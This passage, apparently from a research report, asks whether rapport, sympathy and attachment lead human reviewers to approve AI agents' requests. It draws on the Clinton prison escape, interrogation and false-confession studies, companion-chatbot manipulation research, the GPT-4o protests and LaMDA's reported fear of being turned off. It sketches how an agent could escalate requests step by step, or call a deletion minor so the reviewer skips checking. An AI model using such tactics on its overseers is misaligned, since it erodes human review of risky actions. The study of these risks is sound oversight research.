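A longer relationship might have had more effect, since real scams often last months. But these participants risked only a few minutes and some phone storage, while victims of real scams risk their savings.

### Favors at Clinton Correctional Facility

In June 2015, Richard Matt and David Sweat, who were serving long sentences for murder, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report on the escape a year later. According to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016), her office interviewed Sweat, prison staff and other inmates, but some staff refused to cooperate despite immunity from prosecution.

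Joyce Mitchell, a civilian employee, supervised the tailor shop where both men worked. *NY Prison Escape* (Shapiro, 2015) quotes a former inmate who had worked there with all three about three years earlier and who described secret gifts and shared food. The Inspector General's report dates the escape plan to January 2015, and by then the men had known Mitchell for years.

According to KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison*, which summarizes the report, Mitchell was already known among colleagues for being easy on inmates. She baked cookies for Matt and Sweat and brought them other food. She told police, in statements that ABC News obtained and ABC7 News reported, that Matt made her "feel special" and that she started doing favors for him. She first called his daughter, later got him items he couldn't obtain himself, including glasses with built-in lights, and then smuggled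 in hacksaw blades and chisels. She eventually agreed to drive the getaway car, but panicked on the night of the escape and never arrived.

Gene Palmer, a corrections officer there for 27 years, called himself a "go-to guy" for prisoners. He accepted at least ten paintings and three drawings from the two men. In return he gave them art supplies, then escorted Matt past metal detectors, warned him about possible cell searches and placed the men in neighboring cells. *Guard provided convicts tools denies knowing of escape plan* (*The Bradford Era*, 2015) reports that Palmer also lent Sweat pliers and a screwdriver on four occasions over eight months. He said he let Sweat change some wiring as "a favor", so that the men could cook more easily in their cells.

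Palmer said in a statement that the prisoners gave him information about illegal activity in the prison as well as paintings, according to The Meridian Star's *Guard says he did favors for inmates in exchange for paintings, info* (2015). The information presumably helped him do his job, so his dealings with Matt were partly a trade and partly a case of Cialdini's reciprocity.

About a week before the escape, Palmer carried a package of frozen meat from the tailor shop to Matt's cell. Mitchell had hidden blades inside it. Palmer denied knowing this, and the district attorney, Andrew Wylie, believed him. Wylie thought Palmer had made the delivery at Mitchell's request. If so, Palmer's trust in a colleague may have mattered as much as his relationship with the prisoners.

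### How small favors became serious breaches

Rapport is one explanation for this escalation. In her police statements, Mitchell said she had enjoyed the men's attention and "the thought of a different life". Her motives also included romantic attraction, which goes well beyond the trust and ease a reviewer might feel toward an AI system.

Mitchell gave a different account in a later television interview, reported by Fowler (2015) in *Prison Worker Joyce Mitchell Claims Sexual Abuse by Jailbreak Inmate*. She said she willingly brought the men baked goods but refused when they asked for tools. She said that she gave in only after Matt threatened to hurt her husband, and that Matt had sexually assaulted her. The Inspector General's report, by contrast, describes a sexual relationship. If Mitchell's later account is correct, she gave the men cookies and small favors because of their attention,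 but supplied the blades out of fear. She gave the interview two weeks before her sentencing, so she had a reason to emphasize coercion, though that doesn't make the account false. Matt was dead by then and could not respond.

Earlier favors can also make later ones harder to refuse. The Observer-Reporter's *Prison break casts spotlight on staff-inmate relationships* describes how some prisoners threaten to expose an employee who has already broken a rule. An employee who brings in food out of kindness gives the prisoner leverage. Even without a threat, someone who has helped several times may want to stay consistent, which is another of Cialdini's principles.

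Mitchell also had a simpler reason to believe she could continue. She told her interviewer that she was nervous about getting caught with the baked goods, but nobody stopped her. Each successful delivery was evidence that the next would succeed too, which would have encouraged her whether or not she liked the prisoners.

The case is therefore good evidence that people can move from trivial favors to serious crimes, but weak evidence of how much rapport contributed. It also doesn't really test rapport against argument. The prisoners could give innocent reasons for some early favors, such as wanting to cook, but no honest argument could have persuaded an employee to bring them hacksaw blades.

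Investigators also chose the case because it ended in an escape. Many prison employees spend years with inmates, and nobody has counted how many became friendly with prisoners and still refused improper requests. Experts quoted by the Observer-Reporter disagree with the most obvious lesson, that long acquaintance makes staff more likely to yield. Terry Pelz, a former Texas prison warden, considered new employees more vulnerable than experienced ones, who know how inmates manipulate staff. Palmer's 27 years of experience did not protect him, but one officer's case is not enough to refute Pelz.

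### The checks that failed

Several routine checks could have limited the damage from these relationships. Supervisors knew Mitchell's reputation and were reluctant to put her in charge of the tailor shop, but one testified that "staff shortages and production pressures left her no option", WTSP reported. Officers at the front gate should have searched Mitchell's bag but did not.

Prison officials had begun to investigate Mitchell's relationship with Sweat by February 2015. The Inspector General found that they failed to interview relevant witnesses, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*. The prison removed Sweat from the tailor shop, but this did little good because his partner, Matt, still saw Mitchell there and arranged for Sweat to keep sending her love letters.

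Officers should have checked at night that prisoners were in their cells. Sweat left his cell on about 85 nights, when officers should have made more than 400 checks. The Inspector General concluded that any one of those checks, done properly, would have revealed his absence (Virtanen, 2016, *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*). A search of Matt's cell in March also missed a large hole in the wall.

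Most of these failures had little to do with rapport. An officer could skip a count without ever having spoken to Sweat. The Belfer Center's *The Dannemora Prison Break*, an analysis written before the Inspector General's report, puts more emphasis on complacency. Nobody had escaped from Clinton since the Civil War, and staff had gradually relaxed procedures that seemed unnecessary. Matt and Sweat also lived on an "honor block", where prisoners with records of good behavior had more freedom, so their conduct had earned them weaker supervision regardless of how individual officers felt about them.

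Long acquaintance also helped the prisoners learn how the staff worked. Sweat stayed in his cell on the few nights when he didn't know the officers on duty. The two men chose to escape on the shift of an officer they knew did not make late-night checks, which didn't require his friendship.

The problems continued after the prison replaced its leaders, retrained staff and installed new cameras. In 2018 the Inspector General reported that officers were sleeping on duty and failing to check on inmates properly (BTPM, 2018). East Idaho News, covering the same investigation, reported that the reforms had not ended illicit relationships between staff and prisoners.

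### How far a guard resembles a reviewer

A guard and an approver both spend long periods with a party whose dangerous requests they must refuse. Serious incidents are rare in both jobs, so careful checking can feel pointless after months without one. Both may also depend on the party they supervise. Palmer wanted information from prisoners, and the tailor shop needed their labor. An approver needs an agent's work, and each refusal delays it.

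Prison employees face pressures that most reviewers do not. They may spend more waking hours with inmates than with their own families, and inmates can offer gifts and physical intimacy or threaten violence. Staff usually do favors for inmates in secret, whereas an agent's requests normally leave a written record that someone else can inspect. Prisons also warn staff that inmates will try to manipulate them. A reviewer may not suspect an agent of this, and usually has no reason to.

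In one respect, though, a reviewer's mistake requires much less influence. Mitchell had to smuggle tools past a gate, which clearly broke the rules and put her at considerable personal risk. A reviewer only has to click a button they already click many times a day. Most of an agent's requests deserve approval, so a false approval can feel like ordinary work, and the reviewer need not decide to break any rule.

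Gradual escalation could therefore happen without corruption. An engineer might let an agent read a folder, then edit files in it and later delete them. If the engineer compares each request only with the previous one, none may seem like a large step, even if they would have refused the last request on the first day. Rotating staff might interrupt this, because a new approver would not have agreed to the earlier steps, but neither the romance-scam trial nor the Clinton case tested it.

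Something like Palmer's delivery can also happen in review. The Belfer Center points out that an employee can help a plot without joining it, by relaxing a rule that would have exposed a colleague's deliberate breach. Similarly, a second reviewer who never deals with the agent can repeat a trusted colleague's mistake by approving an action because the colleague did.

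## Interrogation: rapport, sympathy and the presentation of evidence

Interrogation experiments can show more directly than the romance-scam trial or the Clinton escape whether rapport makes people less discerning, because the experimenters control the interviewer's behavior and know which suspects are guilty. They can therefore count how often each style of questioning produces true and false confessions.

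The suspect in these studies corresponds to the reviewer, because the suspect decides whether to give the interviewer what they want, much as a reviewer decides whether to grant an agent's request. A guilty person's confession corresponds to a correct approval, and an innocent person's confession to a false approval. The outcome is disclosure when suspects reveal what they know, and compliance when they sign a statement they know is untrue.

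### Two styles of questioning

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an accusatorial style from an information-gathering one. An accusatorial interviewer assumes the suspect is guilty and wants a confession. The best-known version of this style is the Reid technique, the interrogation method most commonly taught to American police. It combines "maximization", such as rejecting denials and exaggerating or inventing evidence, with "minimization", such as offering excuses and hinting at leniency. Schell Leugers et al. (2026) note that accusatorial tactics can raise stress and promote compliance.

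An information-gathering interviewer wants a full and accurate account, whether or not it incriminates the suspect. They ask open-ended questions, listen, build rapport and use evidence to test what the suspect says. Police in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Norway have adopted one such model, PEACE, named after its five stages (planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, evaluation).

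Interviewers using either style may be friendly and may present evidence, so comparing the two styles is not the same as comparing rapport with argument. The Reid technique also calls for rapport, though only at the start. The styles differ more in how interviewers use evidence. An accusatorial interviewer may try to overwhelm the suspect with it, or lie about it. In the Strategic Use of Evidence approach, the interviewer first gets the suspect to commit to an account, then gradually reveals facts that contradict it, ideally from weaker evidence to stronger.

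Suspects normally know whether they committed the crime, so evidence serves to change their view of how much the interviewer already knows, and therefore of whether the rest is worth hiding. *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions from guilty suspects* (2015) describes a tactic based on this, where interviewers point out contradictions so that suspects will think the evidence against them is stronger and become more forthcoming.

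### Recorded interviews with terrorism suspects

The best-known field evidence for rapport comes from a University of Liverpool team that developed the ORBIT (Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques) coding system. In an account for CREST, a British center for security research, the team says it based the system on more than 1,000 hours of footage of police interviews with terrorism suspects.

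Part of ORBIT comes from motivational interviewing, the counseling method that Argyle's team had GPT-4 imitate. Coders rate how well the interviewer follows five principles:

- **Autonomy:** leaving the suspect free to choose whether to talk.
- **Acceptance:** hearing the suspect's beliefs and explanations without judging them.
- **Adaptation:** responding to changes in the suspect's account.
- **Evocation:** drawing out the suspect's thoughts without adding one's own.
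- **Empathy:** trying to understand the suspect's concerns and point of view, which doesn't require agreeing with it.

Coders also record whether the interviewer's behavior is "adaptive" or "maladaptive". An interviewer can confront a suspect or take control of the conversation in an adaptive way, so ORBIT measures more than friendliness.

*Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (Alison, Alison and colleagues, 2013) applied the system to 58 police interrogators. A larger study, *The right to silence and the permission to talk* (Surmon-Böhr, Alison and colleagues, 2020), analyzed 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects in the United Kingdom. Besides the five principles, it coded four conversational skills (reflective listening, summarizing, "rolling with resistance" and drawing out discrepancies). It examined how these related to the suspect's engagement and to how much information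 the interview produced.

Suspects engaged more when interviewers used these skills, and more engaged suspects gave more information. Behavior contrary to the method was strongly associated with the opposite. In the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*, the psychologist Laurence Alison explains that telling suspects it is in their best interest to talk can create resistance. A feeling of freedom also seemed to matter in the phishing experiment by Wright and colleagues.

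The tapes can't show that rapport caused the disclosures. Being patient and respectful is easier with someone who is already talking, so suspects' cooperation may have improved the interviewers' behavior as well as the other way around. Skilled interviewers may also prepare better or hold back evidence until the right moment. Each suspect appears on an average of about 11 tapes, so the study has far fewer than 804 independent cases. One of the coded skills, drawing out discrepancies, is also partly a way of reasoning with the suspect.

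The best approach may also change over a series of interviews. *Eliciting human intelligence* describes a study by Christiansen, Alison and Alison in which humble behavior by the interviewer, such as asking the suspect for guidance, was effective in the first interview but not in the last. In the last interview, respect and trust were associated with better responses.

Studies that ask prisoners about their own interrogations give less support to rapport. In *Humane Interrogation Strategies are Associated with Confessions, Cooperation, and Disclosure*, Bettens, Cleary and Bull (2024) studied incarcerated people in the United States. Humane treatment was associated with all three outcomes, but rapport-based techniques did not predict any of them. Humane treatment may therefore matter more than attempts to build rapport. *Japanese Interrogation Techniques From Prisoners' Perspectives* surveyed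 291 men convicted of serious crimes and found that the style of questioning made no difference to those who had decided to confess before the interrogation began. Both studies depend on what prisoners remember and are willing to report.

### Training interrogators in rapport

If rapport causes disclosure, teaching interviewers to build it should lead their suspects to disclose more. Two tests of this were supported by the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG), which brings together the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department. The Obama administration set up the group's research program in 2009, after a public debate about the brutal interrogation of detainees following the September 11 attacks. HIG researchers have produced more than 200 publications, and the group also funded ORBIT.

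*Evaluating the effectiveness of a 5-day training on science-based methods of interrogation* (2024) covers 90 investigators who submitted recordings of real suspect interviews from before and after they took the researchers' own course. The course taught rapport-building, better questioning and the cognitive interview, a set of techniques for helping people remember. Investigators used more of these methods afterward but didn't reduce their use of accusatorial tactics.

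In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues evaluated a newer course designed mainly by a police investigator. They compared 82 interviews from before the training with 67 from three to nine months afterward, all by the same 43 investigators. Coders read the transcripts without knowing whether each interview came before or after the training. In the table, d is the change, measured in standard deviations.

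| What the coders rated | Change after training (d) | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relational rapport, such as finding common ground | 0.39 | < .001 |
| Conversational rapport, based on ORBIT | 0.06 | .67 |
| Cognitive interview techniques | 0.40 | .011 |
| Good questioning and active listening | 0.25 | .072 |
| Strategic disclosure of evidence | 0.27 | .075 |
| Accusatorial tactics | −0.05 | .68 |
| Suspect's cooperation | 0.00 | .995 |
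| Information disclosed by the suspect | 0.13 | .38 |

The investigators clearly made more effort to build relationships, but their suspects didn't become more cooperative or disclose significantly more. The rate of admissions and confessions didn't change significantly either.

The paper nevertheless reports that training had positive indirect effects. In its statistical model, training was associated with greater use of the recommended methods, which was associated with more cooperation and disclosure. The second link is a correlation within the interviews, so it has the same weakness as the ORBIT findings. The model also combines rapport with questioning and memory techniques, so it can't isolate what rapport contributed.

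The lack of an overall effect isn't conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for cooperation runs from −0.32 to 0.32, wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. The study also had no untrained comparison group, and the cases after training may have been harder. But if rapport training strongly increased disclosure, the increase should have been visible in the overall results.

### Rapport compared with evidence

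*Validity and effectiveness of interrogation techniques* (2024), a meta-analytic review of 60 studies, found that building rapport, presenting evidence and using techniques that help people remember were each valid ways to improve the amount and accuracy of the information obtained. The evidence was insufficient to judge the other four kinds of technique considered. The review describes a positive relationship as the key to getting valuable information, but showing that rapport and evidence each work doesn't establish which works better.

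A Japanese experiment comes close to directly comparing rapport with evidence. In *Effects of rapport building on confessions in an experimental paradigm*, experienced police officers questioned 234 men about cheating on a problem-solving task. As Catlin and colleagues describe it, the officers focused on the evidence, focused on building a relationship, or simply asked direct questions. Of the 114 men who had cheated, 74 confessed, and the relationship-focused style produced more confessions than direct questioning. This result does not show that building a relationship works better than focusing on the evidence.

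None of the 120 innocent men confessed under any interrogation style. This is only partly reassuring about rapport, because these men were probably better than average at resisting requests to do something wrong. A confederate of the experimenters had tried to get every participant to cheat, and the innocent men were those who had refused.

Another experiment in the Catlin review suggests that rapport need not depend on personal closeness. Huang and Teoh studied interviews with 57 students who had cheated. Some interviewers tried to form a positive personal bond, others built rapport by focusing on the procedure and each person's role in it, and the rest asked direct questions. Students confessed more often with procedure-based rapport than with the personal bond. The result needs replication because each group had only about 19 students, none of them innocent. But it is evidence against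 assuming that a warm relationship is the cause whenever a "rapport" technique succeeds.

### Minimization and false confessions

Minimization is more worrying because it combines sympathetic language with pressure to confess. An interviewer might say that anyone could have made the same mistake, or that the suspect surely meant no harm. *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005) tested how this affects guilty and innocent people.

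A student and a confederate posing as another student solved logic problems, some together and some individually. In the guilty condition, the confederate asked for help on an individual problem, and most students gave it, which broke the rules. In the innocent condition, the confederate didn't ask. An experimenter who didn't know the student's condition then accused the student of sharing answers, said the professor in charge was upset and might treat it as cheating, and asked the student to sign a confession.

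In the minimization condition, the experimenter also expressed sympathy and concern, offered excuses ("I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was") and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. The experimenter offered some students a deal, either with minimization or without it. If they signed, they would only have to return for another session without extra credit. If they refused, the professor would decide what to do.

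| Condition | True confessions | False confessions | Diagnosticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal only | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimization only | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both tactics | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

Diagnosticity is the rate of true confessions divided by the rate of false ones. Minimization reduced it from 7.67 to 4.50, a fall of 41%, and adding the deal brought the total fall to 74%. If half of all suspects were guilty, minimization alone would raise the share of confessions that are false from about 12% to 18%.

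These ratios are less precise than they look. The analysis included 296 students, or about 37 in each of the eight groups, so a false-confession rate of 6% represents about two people and 18% about seven. One more false confession in the condition with neither tactic would have lowered its diagnosticity below 6. Minimization clearly increased confessions overall, but its effects on guilty and innocent students did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides weaker evidence that it reduces diagnosticity by any particular amount.

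It is also unclear how much of the effect came from sympathy. People often interpret minimizing remarks as a promise of leniency, and the explicit deal had a similar effect without any added sympathy. Innocent students reported more pressure to confess when the experimenter used minimization (5.24 versus 3.45 on a scale from 0 to 10), while guilty students did not.

Minimization also differs from the claim about reviewers in who receives the sympathy. The interrogator expresses sympathy for the suspect, who must decide whether to confess, whereas a reviewer who approves something to spare a tired colleague feels sympathy for the colleague. Minimization is closer to an agent reassuring a reviewer that the action is routine and that nobody would blame them for approving it.

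Paton and colleagues tested the effect of a friendly manner more directly (their experiment is also summarized by Catlin and colleagues). Interviewers falsely accused 120 people of stealing a gift voucher, and varied their manner separately from their type of questioning. Friendly interviewers obtained more false confessions than stern ones. This shows that warmth can lead people to comply with a request they should refuse, but because every participant was innocent, the experiment can't show whether friendliness would have increased true confessions by as much or more.

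### Pooled results from 29 experiments

Catlin and colleagues pooled 81 effect sizes from 29 experiments in which the researchers knew whether each suspect was guilty. Their network meta-analysis combined direct comparisons of questioning styles with indirect ones. For example, if the accusatorial and information-gathering styles have each been compared with direct questioning, those results also provide evidence about how the two styles compare with each other.

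The results are odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds of a confession are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio above 1 means higher odds under the style named first.

| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information-gathering vs. direct questioning | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) |
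| Accusatorial vs. direct questioning | 1.33 (0.85 to 2.10) | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) |
| Accusatorial vs. information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05) | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97) |

As a rough illustration, if direct questioning produces the rates in the 2005 experiment (46% true confessions and 6% false ones), the pooled odds ratios imply rates of about 67% and 4% for information-gathering, and about 53% and 16% for the accusatorial style. Diagnosticity would be about 16 for information-gathering, 8 for direct questioning and 3 for the accusatorial style. The figure of 16 is especially uncertain because information-gathering did not significantly reduce false confessions compared with direct questioning.

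Information-gathering interviews, which include rapport, can increase true confessions without a detectable increase in false ones. This is among the best evidence that rapport doesn't have to make people less discerning. But these interviews also involve better questions and no presumption of guilt, and the interviewers may present evidence more carefully. The pooled results can't separate the effect of rapport from the effects of these other differences.

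The evidence has other weaknesses. In 79% of the experiments the suspects were college students, who risked much less than a prison sentence. Results varied considerably between experiments, and there were signs that studies finding no increase in false confessions had gone unpublished, which would exaggerate the harm from accusatorial questioning.

A further analysis split the accusatorial style into separate tactics, including minimization and "evidence ploys", in which the interviewer invents evidence or bluffs about having it. Evidence ploys roughly tripled the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning (odds ratio 2.98). They also produced fewer true confessions than information-gathering. Minimization roughly quadrupled the odds of a false confession compared with information-gathering, but did not differ significantly from direct questioning. Catlin and colleagues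 urge caution about this analysis because the direct and indirect comparisons often gave conflicting results, including on whether minimization or evidence ploys caused more false confessions.

Fabricated evidence is a kind of argument, since it gives a reason to accept a conclusion. These results therefore provide little support for the idea that sympathy causes more errors than argument does, and false reasons seem to be at least as dangerous as sympathy.

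False evidence may work better on people who are less sure of the facts. In a 1996 experiment by Kassin and Kiechel, experimenters accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. All the students who had been typing quickly and were told by a supposed witness that she had seen the mistake signed a confession. Among those who had typed slowly and faced no witness, 35% signed. Cole and colleagues repeated the test with a less ambiguous accusation, breaking a lamp, and none of their 55 students confessed, with or without a false witness. A reviewer who can't tell what a command will do is more like the fast typists than the students accused of breaking a lamp.

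### Sympathy for someone else

A 2019 experiment by Laure Brimbal and colleagues, summarized in CONCEPT's *The virtue of similarity*, tested sympathy in the sense that matters most for reviewers, concern for another person's plight. Each of 116 students worked with a confederate who described a difficult semester with heavy work, falling grades and family problems, and then cheated three times in front of the student. An interviewer later questioned the student about what had happened.

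The interviewer used one of two techniques, both or neither. In the "approach" technique, the interviewer described the student as honest and accountable, and said that they shared these traits. In the "avoid" technique, the interviewer gave the same praise but contrasted the student with the sort of person who breaks rules, to distance the student from the confederate.

Only the approach technique increased rapport. The avoid technique included the same compliment, so praise alone was evidently not enough. Students who felt more rapport were more willing to cooperate, and those who cooperated gave more information. The avoid technique reduced the amount of information students gave.

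When the interviewer used the avoid technique, students who felt more sympathy for the confederate disclosed less. They may have been protecting the confederate from an interviewer who seemed hostile. This finding is only suggestive, because the researchers looked for it after seeing that the technique had failed. They also measured sympathy but didn't vary it, since every student heard about the difficult semester, so the more sympathetic students may have differed in other ways, such as by being more reluctant to inform on anyone.

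Still, rapport and sympathy need separate treatment. In the study, rapport with the interviewer encouraged students to tell the truth, while sympathy for the confederate may have encouraged them to withhold it. A human reviewer might similarly keep quiet about a fault in an agent's work because reporting it would get a struggling colleague into trouble.

### From confession to approval

Most suspects already know the truth, and an interviewer builds rapport to overcome their reluctance to reveal it. Reviewers, by contrast, have to find out whether an action is safe, and their reluctance to approve it may prevent harm. Using rapport to reduce reluctance, which is useful in an interview, could therefore be harmful in review.

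The experiments on false confessions are more relevant, because innocent suspects complied with a request they had good reason to refuse. A reviewer under a deadline may also want to end an awkward exchange quickly, but the suspects faced an accusation and the threat of punishment, and signing offered a way out.

Minimization probably has the closest counterpart in review. An agent that wants permission to delete files could describe the deletion as minor and easy to reverse. Unlike a suspect given vague hints of leniency, the reviewer can often check such claims, for instance by confirming that a backup exists. The reassurance is most dangerous when it persuades the reviewer not to bother checking.

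## Attachment to chatbots and sympathy for machines

Some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months, whereas a suspect usually meets an interrogator only a few times. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an AI character as a friend or romantic partner, and people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

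People who spend this much time with a machine may respond with attachment, sympathy or reasoned moral concern. Attachment means wanting to stay in contact with the machine and being upset at losing it. Sympathy, as before, is concern for its feelings or plight. Reasoned moral concern is a judgment, backed by reasons, that its interests count, and someone can hold it without feeling anything. A user can be attached to a chatbot without thinking it can suffer, and can feel sympathy for a robot after ten minutes with it.

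### Replies to users who say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first audited six apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

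Two of the authors judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, as well as 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's overall figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. Both averages weight every app equally, regardless of how many people use it, so neither is the share of real goodbyes that get a manipulative reply.

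The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows what people did, on average, after the reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent | Messages sent | Words written |
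| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| A hook: it wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure: it complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Neediness: it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the ordinary goodbye. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" is in the number of messages after the hook. The time people stayed rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the instructions told them to, so the experiment can't show that the replies overcame a real wish to leave.

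The needy reply, which appealed most openly to sympathy, had the smallest effect on all three measures. The most effective reply made no argument, but it gave people a reason to stay by offering them something to find out.

Participants also rated how they had felt just after the reply. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent short retorts. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

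Curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of the extra chatting in the second experiment's statistical model. Ordinary manners may explain some of the rest. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and found polite replies in 43% of them. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of the conversations. One participant reassured the needy chatbot and told it to take care of itself.

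In the second experiment, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. People can't build much rapport in ten extra minutes, however, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with the needy reply, which might depend more on a relationship.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how they would react. Neediness and restraint made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the hook did not. The phishing study by Butavicius and colleagues also suggested that obvious persuasion can put people on guard. A reviewer may therefore be more likely to resist an agent that pleads than one that keeps finding another reason to continue.

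### Weeks of daily conversation

Longer trials give a better idea of how a relationship with a chatbot affects people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships with family and friends.

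The chatbot was also less habit-forming than the games. In a survey four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot after the study, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could have missed small effects on loneliness or relationships, but the gap in continued use was large.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more benefit to their relationships. This is a correlation between two sets of ratings by the same people, and the researchers did not vary how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

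Guingrich and Graziano review earlier studies with conflicting findings about attachment. Croes and Antheunis (2021) found that 118 people grew less attracted to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and told it less about themselves. Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to use newer chatbots socially and emotionally for five weeks, and found that attachment grew but dependency did not.

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner directly in a much larger trial with the 2,028 people they had surveyed. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to intensely "relationship-seeking", using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its output toward a trait. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for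 four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

The next table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
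| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The helpfulness result is the most reassuring for human review. A friendlier manner had at most a small effect on how useful people thought the model was (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3 points), even as they grew more attached to it. But the conversations had no correct answers, and the trial didn't test whether attached users overlooked mistakes.

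Reliance, which is closer to compliance, rose only slightly. It varied more with the topic than with the manner of conversation, and people who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics.

Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, and the most intense one put people off. The appeal also faded, with the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single conversations, when this appeal is strongest.

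The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. This null result is more informative than Guingrich and Graziano's because the sample was much larger. For emotional health, the confidence interval excludes effects bigger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool talked to a model only once. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so longer contact may not fully explain the difference. Participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the cold ones,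 so warmth had no clear overall effect on the trial's only behavioral measure of attachment.

### Protests over GPT-4o

Some users object strongly when a company changes or removes a chatbot. When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT. That April, OpenAI had reversed an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

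These users tried to change a company's decision about a model, and in August they succeeded. The protests are therefore evidence of how users acted as well as how they felt. Attachment was not the only motive, since some users had built GPT-4o into their work or preferred its writing. People who didn't mind the change had no reason to post, so the volume of complaints doesn't show how common attachment was.

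### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of sympathy for an AI system involves Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization whose job was to test the system. In the fall of 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, to find out whether it used discriminatory or hateful language, as Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*.

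Lemoine, who is also a Christian mystic priest, asked LaMDA some questions about religion and followed up out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). LaMDA also wrote that it was sometimes lonely and had a deep fear of being turned off.

Argument also influenced Lemoine. He thought that Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which lets a robot protect itself only if this doesn't conflict with human orders or safety, made robots slaves. LaMDA asked him whether a butler was a slave. When he answered that butlers get paid, it replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. The exchange changed his mind about the law, and he told Tiku that LaMDA's apparent awareness of its own needs had drawn him in.

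Lemoine concluded that LaMDA was a person. He told Tiku that he had reached this conclusion as a priest and had then tried to prove it with experiments. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes his idea of personhood as expansive, in that a person need not be human.

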